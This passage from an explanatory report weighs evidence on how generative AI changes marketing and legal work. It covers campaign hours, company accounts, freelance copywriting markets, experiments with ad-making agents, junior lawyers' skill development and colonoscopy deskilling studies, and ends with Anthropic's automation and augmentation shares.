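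| Approve everything | Manager 4, compliance reviewer 3 | Manager 4, compliance reviewer 3 |
| Place and test the advertisements | Media buyer 8 | Media buyer 5 |
| Measure and report the results | Analyst 9, manager 2 | Analyst 3, manager 2, AI compiles the figures |
| Total | 100 | 47 |

Before AI, the analyst spent more than two days reading reviews, returns records and competitors' pages. AI now groups thousands of comments in minutes, and the analyst checks a sample of each group and follows up anything odd, such as the number of people who returned the cream because they expected a scent. The copywriter used to write a handful of headlines and now picks from 50, rewriting the few that are nearly right. The designer still does more of the old work, because pictures of the jar have to match the real product.

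AI saves the most time on adapting the advertisement for each channel, such as a social network, a search page or an email, because that work is repetitive and the copywriter and designer have already made the important choices. Approval takes as long as before, provided the approved claims stay word for word in every version. AI can assemble the figures for the results report, but the analyst has to judge whether customers would have bought the cream anyway, for example by comparing sales in towns where the advertisements ran with sales in similar towns where they didn't.

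The copywriter's time per campaign falls from 22 hours to 7 and the designer's from 30 to 14, while the manager still needs 10. To keep the copywriter as busy as before, the company would have to run about three times as many campaigns, which would also triple the manager's hours. If the manager doesn't have that much time, the company needs less of the copywriter's.

### What companies report about themselves

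Publicis Sapient had its marketers write down every task they did, then sorted the tasks by how much of each AI could do. *AI can do in minutes what marketing teams spent weeks on* (Birchall, 2026) puts the number of tasks at 2,000. The company's July account gives more than 700, of which AI could lead more than 500, or about 70%. Another version from the company gives more than 1,200, of which AI could automate or support "over 50 percent". The list may have grown as more teams joined, but the proportions also changed.

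The department had failed twice before it made the list. It first told staff to use AI tools and report back after six months. They worked a little faster, but a campaign still went through more than 50 handoffs and took 20 days to launch. One manager compared it to "a farmer plugging electricity into their horse", according to teaching material on the project from the Darden School of Business. A rough calculation shows why faster work hardly helped. If each handoff adds a wait of two working hours, 50 handoffs add twelve and a half working days, however quickly people write. The department then built a system to run whole campaigns without people, but quality dropped sharply because the system lacked context.

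The third attempt started from the task list. In 15 workshops, the marketers divided their tasks into those AI could lead, those it could assist with and those that needed human judgement. Marketers then built the AI assistants, on the reasoning that a content strategist, unlike an engineer, can tell a strong campaign brief from a weak one. Finally, the department connected the assistants into complete workflows. In one example from the Darden School, a campaign went from 50 contacts or approvals to nine. At two hours each, those nine would add a little over two working days of waiting.

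Publicis Sapient reports that launches now take three to five days and that human labour has fallen from 100 hours to an estimated 14. In the face cream campaign, the manager and the compliance reviewer alone need 13 hours, so a company could reach 14 only by cutting briefing and approval as well as nearly all the other work. Publicis Sapient appears to have done that, since it keeps human checks only where it thinks judgement matters. A consultancy advertising its services also has fewer claims to verify than a cosmetics company.

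Cutting 20 days to between three and five is a reduction of at least 75%, but the company reports a 50% improvement in overall time to market, perhaps because not all its work goes through the new system. All the figures come from the company, which sells the AI platform that runs the workflows. It had no comparison group, so its marketing might have improved anyway over those three years.

Marketers also wrote new job descriptions and explained how they would use the time they had saved. Campaign managers became "journey orchestrators", and social media staff moved from publishing posts to creating them. The aim was growth without more spending or staff, which is a better result for the marketers than layoffs but also a reason not to expect the department to hire.

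Twilio, which sells software for communicating with customers, describes a similar change on a smaller scale. Its marketing chief, Koehler (2026), reports in *We shrank 2 weeks of work down to one day with AI* that research and personalised content for a single campaign used to take more than two weeks and now take less than a day. The team runs up to 15 campaigns aimed at particular client companies each quarter, up from three. Research and writing became at least ten times faster, but the number of campaigns rose at most fivefold, so something else now limits the team. Koehler points to the work around the AI model, such as cleaning up customer data and connecting tools not designed to work together.

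Koehler also describes how the team used AI to adapt a campaign for France, and the AI put a beret on everybody in the pictures. Anybody could see that this was silly, and the team didn't run it. Catching a subtler mismatch, such as a tone too familiar for French business customers, would have required somebody who knew the market.

Faster campaigns matter only if they bring in customers. Rebecca Dibb-Simkin, who runs marketing at Octopus Energy, Britain's largest household energy supplier, learned this early on at a presentation about Yellow Pages advertisements. A 72-year-old client, who judged marketing only by the business it created, called it the worst thing he had seen in 50 years with the business. Dibb-Simkin told Birchall that marketing "is about getting customers". In the same article, Teresa Barreira, Publicis Sapient's marketing chief, said that performance reports used to take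 a team weeks and served as evidence of its value. Now that AI compiles them in minutes, they are very little evidence of that.

Few companies can pass Dibb-Simkin's test. Khaled Yafi, head of the drinks manufacturer The Berry Company, said in *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* (Daftari, 2026) that AI had streamlined some of its marketing but that higher sales were hard to attribute to it. *Sprinklr opens beta of six AI agents that turn briefs into campaigns* (Rijo, 2026) reports research, backed by the software vendor Sprinklr, in which 92% of 807 American practitioners claimed success with AI but only 27% could quantify the results precisely. Marketing chiefs also have a reason to sound confident, as 94% of the 300 surveyed by the consultancy BCG said their chief executive expected significantly more of marketing than two years earlier.

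### People and AI agents making advertisements

Experiments give firmer answers than company accounts because researchers decide at random who works with AI. In an early experiment from 2023, Noy and Zhang found that AI cut the time for mid-level professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%, with larger gains for weaker writers. But they measured the quality of documents, which may not predict whether an advertisement increases sales.

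Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, went further and ran the advertisements their participants made. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with either another participant or an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, choose stock pictures and generate new ones, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. Participants didn't know which kind of partner they had, though nearly 95% of those working with the AI guessed correctly.

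People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people in human pairs. The totals imply that a human pair made about 7.7 advertisements and a person with AI about 5.8, so an employer who replaced one member of each pair with the agent would get about three-quarters of the output for half the labour. Ju and Aral describe the agent as a partial substitute for a human colleague. They had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't measure how much the agent added to one person's work.

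A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. The text from people working with AI scored 0.32 points higher, and their images scored 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral suggest that two people who disagree about a picture talk it over until they find one they both like, which is harder to do with an AI partner that judges pictures poorly. The AI group's texts also resembled one another more.

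In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two groups' advertisements did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The margin of error on clicks runs from about 6% fewer to 4% more for the AI group, so a large advantage for either group is unlikely.

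Better text helped, but very little. Each extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so the AI group's 0.32-point advantage corresponded to about 1% more clicks, or about 15 extra clicks per million appearances at the click rates in this test. The weaker images may have raised the cost per click slightly, but that effect was too uncertain to rely on.

People paired with the AI agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. Those who handed over more of the writing got better text but less variety. Those who kept to instructions and planning got better advertisements with no loss of variety. Friendly conversation helped human pairs produce more, but people who chatted this way with the AI produced fewer and worse advertisements. Ju and Aral didn't assign these styles at random, so more capable people may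 have chosen the more businesslike one.

The participants were members of the public, not professional marketers, and image generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so today's tools might remove the penalty for images. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, because marketers benefit from making many advertisements mainly by testing them and keeping the best. If a team makes 15 advertisements instead of 10 and their click rates follow a bell curve, the best of 15 will on average be about 13% further above the mean than the best of 10. But if AI also reduces the spread of click rates by only about 11%, the advantage disappears. Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar click rates, so whether this happens in practice is an open question.

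Oguz Acar, a marketing professor at King's College London, cited the experiment to Daftari as evidence that making more advertisements is different from running better campaigns. He added that much of the evidence that AI improves sales concerns AI helping people, not agents working with little supervision. That evidence only weakly supports handing whole campaigns to AI.

### Choosing the advertisement that works

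Newer evidence suggests that AI can produce better advertisements than people, as long as somebody tests them. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to generate variations of advertisements written by people. A second model, trained on the company's past experiments, ranks the variations, and the AI uses the ranking to write a few more. Customers then see the leading candidates in a live test that adapts as results come in.

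In a test of 50 advertisements, the six best had all been refined by AI. The best of them got 45.1% more engagement than the best one written by a person. This figure probably overstates AI's advantage somewhat, because the winner of a large test usually leads partly by luck. If the test had more AI versions than human ones, AI also had more chances to win.

The ranking model was bad at picking winners. The advertisement it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. But its top 30 included five of the six advertisements that beat the best human one, whereas a random 30 would have included between three and four on average. A marketer could therefore use such a model to discard the weakest candidates and leave the final choice to customers. People wrote the starting advertisements, so the result is weak evidence of what AI would do without human work to build on.

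The same tool can also help in one part of marketing and do nothing in another. Eve, in *An online retailer added generative AI to seven jobs*, summarises a study in which researchers tested AI with a large international retailer during 2023 and 2024. Sales rose by 2.1% when AI-written product descriptions appeared alongside the sellers' own. AI-written marketing messages sent to customers' phones produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and AI titles for online advertisements did slightly worse than the sellers' titles. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%.

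AI may help most where customers would otherwise have had too little information or no answer. Sellers had already written titles for their advertisements, so AI had less to add there. If so, for the face cream, the long list of customers' questions would be a better place to start than the headline.

### What employers now ask for

If AI makes copy easy to produce and testing shows which versions work best, employers should want fewer people to write and more people to decide what to write and why. The American Marketing Association's 2026 report on marketing careers suggests that they do. It combines a survey of more than 1,400 marketers with interviews and job-advertisement data, according to Reason Why's *Menos ejecución y más criterio*, an article in the Spanish trade press.

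American marketing vacancies fell by more than 8% in 2025, but the number of companies advertising them rose by 5%, so the average company advertised about 12% fewer. The share of marketing vacancies that mentioned AI rose from 8% in January to 15% in December. Jobs centred on execution, such as copywriter, content producer and search specialist, lost ground to marketing strategists and to new specialities, such as getting brands into AI systems' answers and selling to AI agents that shop for customers.

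The association's report also cites an analysis of 180 million job advertisements worldwide from January 2023 to October 2025. Demand fell for staff without management duties and for middle managers but stayed roughly stable for senior people. This matches the made-up campaign, in which the manager's hours hold steady while the analyst's, copywriter's and designer's shrink. But the analysis covers all occupations, and companies may have cut junior vacancies for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates.

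Most of the change seems to be happening under old job titles rather than new ones. DIGIT's *AI in Marketing Work and the Labor Market* (2026) collected European job advertisements from late 2025 by searching for "AI marketing". The search mostly returned ordinary jobs in branding, social media or e-commerce, and few had AI in the title. Employers apparently treat AI as part of a marketer's work rather than a separate profession, much as they did with prompt writing. Because the study looked mainly at job titles, it couldn't measure how much the work itself had changed.

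Publicis Sapient now hires, trains and promotes marketers for three abilities, which it calls story architecture (working out what a campaign should say), data fluency (reading the results correctly) and journey orchestration (making the advertisements, emails and web pages fit together). These are familiar skills. Working out what a campaign should say requires knowing what good copy is, so marketers still need writing skill even though their job no longer consists of writing.

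### Copywriting sold by the piece

Freelance copywriters have had a much harder time. Many sell finished text to clients who do everything else themselves, so the writing is easy to separate from the rest of the campaign. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that employment and earnings on an online freelance marketplace fell in the categories of work most exposed to generative AI.

Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that advertisements for content writing (blogs, articles and similar text) on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of all advertisements fell by another 0.57 percentage points to 1.27%, a loss of almost a third. Content writing also accounted for more than 14% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, so people seem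 to be writing for themselves what they used to buy.

Persuasive copy may have held up better. Upwork's separate category for sales and marketing copywriting is not among the 15 that lost the most share in the latest year, so its share fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, if at all. However, the category may be so small that even a tiny change is a serious loss, and much of the decline may have come earlier.

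Demand moved towards work that ends in a finished product. Video and animation gained 1.38 percentage points of share in the latest year, and marketing and brand strategy gained 0.20. Of the 63 categories, 43 followed the expected pattern, losing share if people used ChatGPT heavily for that kind of work and gaining it if they didn't. The other 20 did not, so AI use explains only part of the change.

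Clients also pay more for projects that involve AI. Chin and colleagues compared advertisements in the same category and month and found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher when the work called for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from larger projects rather than higher hourly rates.

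AI-related projects also combine tasks in less familiar ways. Chin and colleagues counted how often clients had asked for each pair of tasks together before generative AI, and called a pair uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 advertisements. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of task pairs in AI-related projects and 2.4% in others. Nearly all of them joined two tasks that had each been common separately, such as AI-generated video and conventional editing. Within AI-related work, plain AI-written content lost share between 2023 and 2025, while managing social media campaigns and automating marketing gained share.

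OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the claim that AI creates bigger projects, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts. The comparison also can't show that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with large budgets may be more likely to want AI. Most importantly, the data track advertisements, not people, so we can't tell from them whether a writer who lost blog work went on to win one of the larger projects.

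In 2026, Yiu and co-authors found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their previous fields and bid for higher-value contracts, although skills specific to the old field could hold them back. Freelancers who bid for these contracts may not win them. A blog writer who bids to run a whole campaign, for example, competes with people who have already run several.

Copywriters' accounts are bleaker. The journalist Brian Merchant published the stories of 12 copywriters in December 2025, a collection Willison (2025) called "a tough read" in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*. *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did* (Chan, 2025) retells several of them. Marcus Wiesner's agency, which wrote for startups and small businesses, had eight staff and revenue of $600,000 a year. By 2025 it was making less than $10,000, because its clients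 had decided ChatGPT was good enough. Another copywriter had trained people, then trained AI to do the same work, and lost the job once the AI could do it.

Brian Penny's experience suggests that AI doesn't only take the easy work. Penny wrote articles for executives, and the most valuable part was interviewing them for information nobody could find online. Then the executives began answering the questions with ChatGPT. Penny's income from writing fell from between $40,000 and $50,000 a year to $12,000. Penny's interviewing skill could protect that income only if clients cared whether the articles contained anything new.

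Merchant asked for stories from people who had lost work to AI, so the collection can't show how common such losses are. A copywriter for software companies made this objection on the forum Hacker News and described the opposite experience. Clients tried to fix AI drafts themselves, gave up and hired the copywriter for projects as large as before AI, at current rates. This one anonymous comment is weaker evidence than 12 named or detailed accounts, and the Upwork figures suggest that the losses are widespread. But the difference between Wiesner's small clients and the copywriter's software clients suggests which kinds of client still buy copy.

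### The same skill with two prices

The client's size can matter, as a made-up example shows. A shop owner whose time is worth $60 an hour needs a product page. The owner could spend five hours writing it, at a cost of $300, or pay a freelancer $300 and spend an hour on the briefing, for a total of $360. If the freelancer's better copy raises the page's profit by 3%, the extra $60 is worth paying on any page that would otherwise make more than $2,000 in profit.

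With AI, the owner can now produce a decent page in an hour and a half, at a cost of $90. Hiring the freelancer costs $270 more, which is worth it only if the page earns over $9,000. The freelancer writes as well as before and still adds 3% to profit, but clients whose pages earn between $2,000 and $9,000 now have a reason to leave. To win back the smallest of them, the freelancer would have to charge $90. If a page used to take five hours, the freelancer would have to finish it in an hour and a half to earn the same hourly rate, and would need more than three times as many clients to earn the same income.

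A marketer with the same skill inside a larger company already knows the customers and the permitted claims, so nobody has to spend an hour on a briefing. Improving an AI draft takes the marketer half an hour and costs the company $30. If this also adds 3% to a page's earnings, it is worth doing on any page that earns more than $1,000. A page that earns $5,000 is therefore worth the marketer's time, though it earns too little to justify hiring the freelancer. AI also lets the marketer apply the same judgement to more pages.

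The marketer also learns from each test which headline sold the cream and can use that knowledge in the next brief, so their skill improves with every campaign. A freelancer who delivers a page and moves on usually doesn't see the results and learns only what clients choose to pass on.

None of this guarantees the marketer a raise. The company keeps the extra profit unless the marketer is hard to replace, and Noy and Zhang's finding that weaker writers gain most suggests that ordinary writing skill is becoming less rare. Skilled writers are more likely to earn higher pay if they also have knowledge that a new hire would take months to acquire. The company may also need fewer marketers, since the copywriter's hours on the made-up campaign fell by two-thirds.

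Freelancers can get some of the marketer's advantages by selling more than text. A copywriter who manages a client's email campaigns for a year knows the customers, sees the results and doesn't need a new briefing every time. The larger projects on Upwork suggest that some clients want to buy work this way. Advertising agencies face the same choice, because they have traditionally charged for labour and production, and Google, Meta and Amazon are automating parts of campaign planning and delivery. Forrester, a research firm, projected that agencies would cut 15% of their jobs in 2026, partly because of automation.

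## How beginners acquire the skill when AI writes the first draft

Lawyers and marketers who can judge an AI draft mostly learned to do so by writing their own. An associate who has written a hundred liability clauses, and had a partner send back the bad ones, easily notices a missing exception. AI takes over this writing early because it is one of the easiest parts of a junior's work to hand over. If beginners stop doing it, the skill that the reorganised role depends on may disappear when the people who already have it leave the profession.

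Beginners could lose a lot of drafting practice. An associate who spent 1,800 hours a year on contracts like the supply contract used to complete about 129 of them, writing each first draft by hand. With AI, the same associate can complete 225 and write none by hand. The associate now reads more contracts and sits in on more negotiations, which should teach something. But most of the drafting time now goes on checking, and Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers, especially juniors, struggle to evaluate AI answers on unfamiliar issues.

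AI could leave a beginner with a poor understanding of the current matter, which would show as soon as the other side's lawyer asked a question. It could also keep the beginner from learning how to handle the next matter, which is a more serious harm and much harder to measure. As Salinas (2026) explains, the central purpose of legal teaching is to develop judgement, not just to convey facts.

### A trial that took the AI away

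Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors at the University of Minnesota, tested the first kind of harm in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). They randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year law students into two groups and gave them four tasks in a row. According to the instructions quoted in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, each student played an associate whose partner wanted to know the law on servitudes over personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to an object when somebody sells it.

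The results in the table come from *The evidence underneath* (2026), a review of about fifty papers and essays on AI and education.

| Task | Time allowed | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the rule from five sources | 75 minutes | One group | The AI group's memos scored 60% higher |
| Answer six questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody | 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers, effectively equal |
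| Apply the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | The group that had used AI scored 24% higher |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse |

The professors had preregistered a prediction that students who started with AI would do worse once they lost it, but those students did better. The advantage disappeared when the professors controlled for the quality of the first memo, so it came from those students' better first memos. Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped students understand the rules and that they retained this understanding.

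Students could look at their own first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may have done better simply because it had better notes. The two groups scored the same on a test without notes, which supports this explanation, although the test's six questions were too few to detect a small difference. Lawyers normally have their notes, so the benefit is real either way, but if it came only from better notes, it doesn't show that the students became more skilled.

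The AI group also read the sources. Its members uploaded them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for a summary, and were then instructed to read the sources, check the summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial didn't test what happens when students simply paste the summary into an email.

A reader objected in Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the group without AI used 69 minutes on average. But with an average so close to the limit, many students probably ran out of time. Some of AI's benefit may therefore have been extra time to think, which a lawyer with a looser deadline would already have.

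The more important limit is the trial's length, about three hours. Students did not summarise a second set of unfamiliar sources without AI, so the trial could not show whether they were learning to summarise or had only learned this rule. They had also all finished the first year of law school, so they were not complete beginners. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that nobody has data on long-term skill development and called it the biggest risk.

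### Strong memos that got worse

In the revision task, everyone could use AI and had 20 minutes to perfect the client memo. *The evidence underneath* reports that the lowest scorer gained 1.9 points and the highest lost 8.1, although the professors had expected everyone to improve.

Schwarcz speculates that the students were tired and short of time and accepted too many of the AI's changes. AI can make a precise sentence vague by changing a few words, and writers often miss this in their own work because they know what they meant. The AI's revisions also added repetition. In the refrigeration contract, replacing "the price paid in that contract year" with "the annual price" would make the sentence smoother but might start an argument about which year applies.

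Part of the pattern may be a statistical effect. Grading is never perfectly consistent, so the memos with the highest scores include some that graders marked generously. Even without revision, the highest scores would tend to fall the second time and the lowest would tend to rise. The trial had no group that revised without AI, which would have shown how much this mattered.

Earlier results are mixed. Duncan (2023), in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, reports on 48 Minnesota students who sat one exam paper without AI and another with GPT-4. With AI, the weaker students' scores rose by 45%, while the top students' scores fell by 20%. Schwarcz says strong students also gained in the later trial with o1-preview and Vincent AI. He suspects that rushed revision, not the AI's ability, caused the problem in the latest trial.

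Beginners are badly placed to revise an AI's first draft, because they have to tell which of two versions of a sentence is better and they are still learning to make that judgement.

### Doctors working without AI again

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine, where researchers can count what doctors find. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

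The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they saw the fall at several clinics and in most of the doctors.

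The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, though the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Skill built over 28 years also seems unlikely to disappear in three months. A drop in attention is more plausible, and Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest doctors become less motivated and focused when the AI is off. Attention may be easier to recover than skill, but patients are no better off until it returns.

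A newer Norwegian study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, counting those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
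| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance barely changed. The margin of error allows for a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish study's main estimate. The two studies used different measures and included few doctors, so the Norwegian result weakens the Polish one without refuting it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, told Scientific American that the field needs more studies and that there is no established remedy for such losses.

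The inexperienced doctors are more like junior lawyers. They found more growths while using the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were no better than at the start. The researchers had expected the gain to last. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a tool can improve beginners' work for months without improving their own skill.

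People who draft with AI may also remember less of the text. *The evidence underneath* describes an MIT study in which Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first essay, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a single sentence from it, compared with 11% of the others. This doesn't show that they had become worse writers, but it does show why a lawyer would have trouble in court with a brief they had signed but not written.

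### What separates learning from losing skill

These studies differ in what AI left for the person to do. The Minnesota students used AI for the opening step and then had to do a harder one alone. The essay writers could let AI produce the finished work. In the colonoscopies, AI highlighted growths while the doctor was still looking, so a beginner could see the answer without first deciding alone. AI seems to do the least harm when the learner then has to complete a demanding step without it.

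It may also help to try the work before using AI. In the last session of the essay study, a small group of 18 people swapped methods. Those who had written their earlier essays unaided and then used ChatGPT remembered more of their work than those who had started with ChatGPT. The Minnesota students started with AI and showed no measurable harm, but they had learned to read cases the year before. So the order may matter less within a single task than over the whole course of training. In the three-month trial with patent lawyers, experienced lawyers also improved more than beginners in their ability to work without AI afterwards.

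Feedback has the weakest direct evidence because none of these experiments varied it, but the argument that it matters is strong. An associate finds out what they got wrong when a partner corrects a clause they wrote, but if AI wrote the clause, the associate may see only the AI's mistakes. The partner can still teach the associate by asking why they approved the clause, but a busy partner will probably just fix the text.

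A trainee could spend half an hour drafting the liability clause, then ask AI for a version and compare both with the playbook. A trainee who had forgotten that the indemnity in clause 12 might fall outside the cap would notice their own omission. If they read only the AI's version, they might never wonder why it dealt with the indemnity.

### Learning from work that is slightly too hard

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, put this kind of learning into an economic model. Workers in it build skill by doing tasks that require more than they can already do. A task at or below their level teaches them nothing, and one far above it teaches them little. In simplified form, for one kind of skill,

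next year's skill = (1 − δ) × h + the sum over all tasks of s × g × e^(−λ × g)

Here h is the worker's current skill, s is the share of time spent on a task, and g is the gap between the skill the task requires and the worker's own, or zero if the worker is already good enough. A share δ of the worker's skill fades each year, and λ controls how quickly a task becomes too hard to learn from. The worker learns fastest when g equals 1/λ.

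Suppose an associate has a skill of 3, δ is 5% and λ is 1. A year spent entirely on proofreading, which requires a skill of 3, would add 0 points. A year of drafting routine clauses (skill 4) would add 0.37 points, a year of negotiating small contracts (skill 5) would add 0.27, and a year of leading major negotiations (skill 7) would add 0.07. The table shows how the associate's skill changes under three divisions of the year.

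| How the associate spends the year | Skill gained | Skill faded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% drafting, 20% proofreading, 20% major negotiations | 0.24 | 0.15 | +0.09 |
| AI drafts; 50% proofreading, 50% major negotiations | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| AI drafts; 60% small negotiations, 20% proofreading, 20% major negotiations | 0.18 | 0.15 | +0.03 |

In the second row, AI has taken over the only task that was slightly too hard for the associate. The remaining work is either too easy or far too hard, so the associate gets worse, even though the work is more important. In the third row, the firm fills the gap with small negotiations, and the associate improves again, but more slowly than before.

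AI can also simplify a task without taking it over. If it lowers the skill needed for drafting from 4 to 3, the associate still drafts but learns nothing from it. But if it lowers the skill needed for a major negotiation from 7 to 6, perhaps by explaining the other side's points as they come up, the associate learns twice as much per hour. So AI can help beginners learn from work that used to be beyond them, if the firm gives them that work.

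Althoff and Reichardt assume that a worker can't enforce a promise about which tasks the job will contain, so firms in their model assign work based on this year's output and have no reason to consider what it teaches. Real firms do sometimes pay for training. Ropes & Gray, for example, counts 400 hours of AI practice towards first-year associates' targets. But a firm bears the cost of teaching an associate who may leave, and many firms are now hiring fewer beginners.

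When Althoff and Reichardt apply the model to AI, average skill falls, partly because simpler tasks give workers less reason to build it. Verbal skills lose the most value, and law is among the college subjects that lose value. Average wages still rise by 28% in their middle scenario, mostly because AI makes workers faster and takes over some tasks entirely.

That optimistic result assumes that nobody has to check the tasks machines complete, which doesn't fit legal work. If people have to check them, and learn how by doing the same tasks themselves, losing that practice does more harm than the model accounts for. Althoff and Reichardt also used the careers of Americans who were already working decades before generative AI to estimate how people learn, so their estimates can't show whether checking an AI draft teaches as much as writing one. It might, if the checking is hard enough and somebody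 tells the beginner what they missed.

### What schools and firms do instead

Law schools mostly teach students to work without AI first and add it later. Schwarcz bans AI for first-year students, including in exams, but admits having no data to support the ban. According to *The evidence underneath*, Stanford's first-year course in legal research and writing excludes AI in the first semester. In the second, students use it on simulated work like a summer associate's.

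Other exercises train students to review. Mark Lemley, who teaches intellectual property law at Stanford, has students grade AI-written answers. Some teachers recommend that students hand in their conversations with the AI along with the finished work, so that the teacher can see which ideas were the students' own.

Schools could also use AI as a tutor. The ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* describes a Stanford-led study in which professors from 14 law schools wrote 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask about contracts. Both the professors and two Google AI tools answered them. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answers about 75% of the time. This shows that the answers were good, but not that students learn more from reading them, and the beginners in Norway are a reason not to assume they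 do.

The evidence for these practices is therefore indirect. The Minnesota trial comes closest to a test of supervised AI use, since it prescribed a routine of summarising, reading and checking, and it found no short-term harm. Drawing on the trial, Schwarcz told Law360 that lawyers should use AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a project, only where they can assess and explain its reasoning, and as little as possible when tired or rushed. A proper test of a training programme would compare how well its graduates and similar people who hadn't taken it review an unfamiliar draft without AI, preferably a year or more later.

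Firms don't have to wait for that. An associate working on the supply contracts could write one first draft in ten by hand. Each takes four hours longer, so writing about 21 a year would take around 86 extra hours, just under 5% of the associate's year. At $500 an hour, that is $43,000 in fees that clients would probably refuse to pay. This is much cheaper than 400 hours of training, but 21 drafts is far fewer than 129, and nobody knows how many are enough.

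A firm that plants mistakes in old files to measure its reviewers can also use those files to teach juniors. For example, a junior reviews a contract with a missing exception, then learns straight away whether they found it. A partner can then briefly ask the junior to defend the contract without looking at the AI's notes. In an article for the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, a partner proposes much the same test, saying that a lawyer who can't defend an argument without going back to the tool doesn't yet own it.

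Marketing teams can give feedback more easily because customers provide it. A junior copywriter at the cosmetics company could spend a morning reading complaints about the face cream, write five headlines by hand and predict which will sell best. The team would then test them alongside the AI's, and within a week or two the junior would know whether the prediction was right. The lesson works only if the junior predicts before seeing the results, and if somebody experienced explains why a headline that sold more cream still shouldn't run.

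## Evidence on employment, pay and hiring

Some law firms have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors develop judgement, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's interviews with its customers. But this trains only the juniors a firm still hires, and they benefit only if the skill still earns a decent wage.

Researchers have studied every part of the augmentation pattern, including output, new tasks, employment and pay, but rarely for the same people. The results look fairly good for experienced workers and worse for beginners.

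### Delegating to Claude and working with it

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Economic Index classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation when it started in early 2025. In the September 2025 edition, automation led by 49% to 47% on Claude.ai, the version people use directly. In November 2025, Anthropic counted 52% as augmentation and 45% as automation. The augmentation share was 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

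These shares are a rough guide to how people work. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user asks the AI to edit an email and then to make it more casual. By that definition, a copywriter who rejects a headline and asks for a shorter one has automated the task, even though the copywriter did all the judging.

The shares also include conversations that aren't about work. Anthropic (2026) classified 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 as personal and 12% as coursework, which leaves 46% for work. The shares can also change when people move between products. If two of every 100 conversations in November had moved to another product, and both were automated, the augmentation share would have risen from 52% to 53% without anybody changing how they worked.

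Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more to it. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation. The share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Over the three months to February, the share of this use that automated sales and outreach at least doubled. This work includes researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, which marketing and sales teams used to do by hand.

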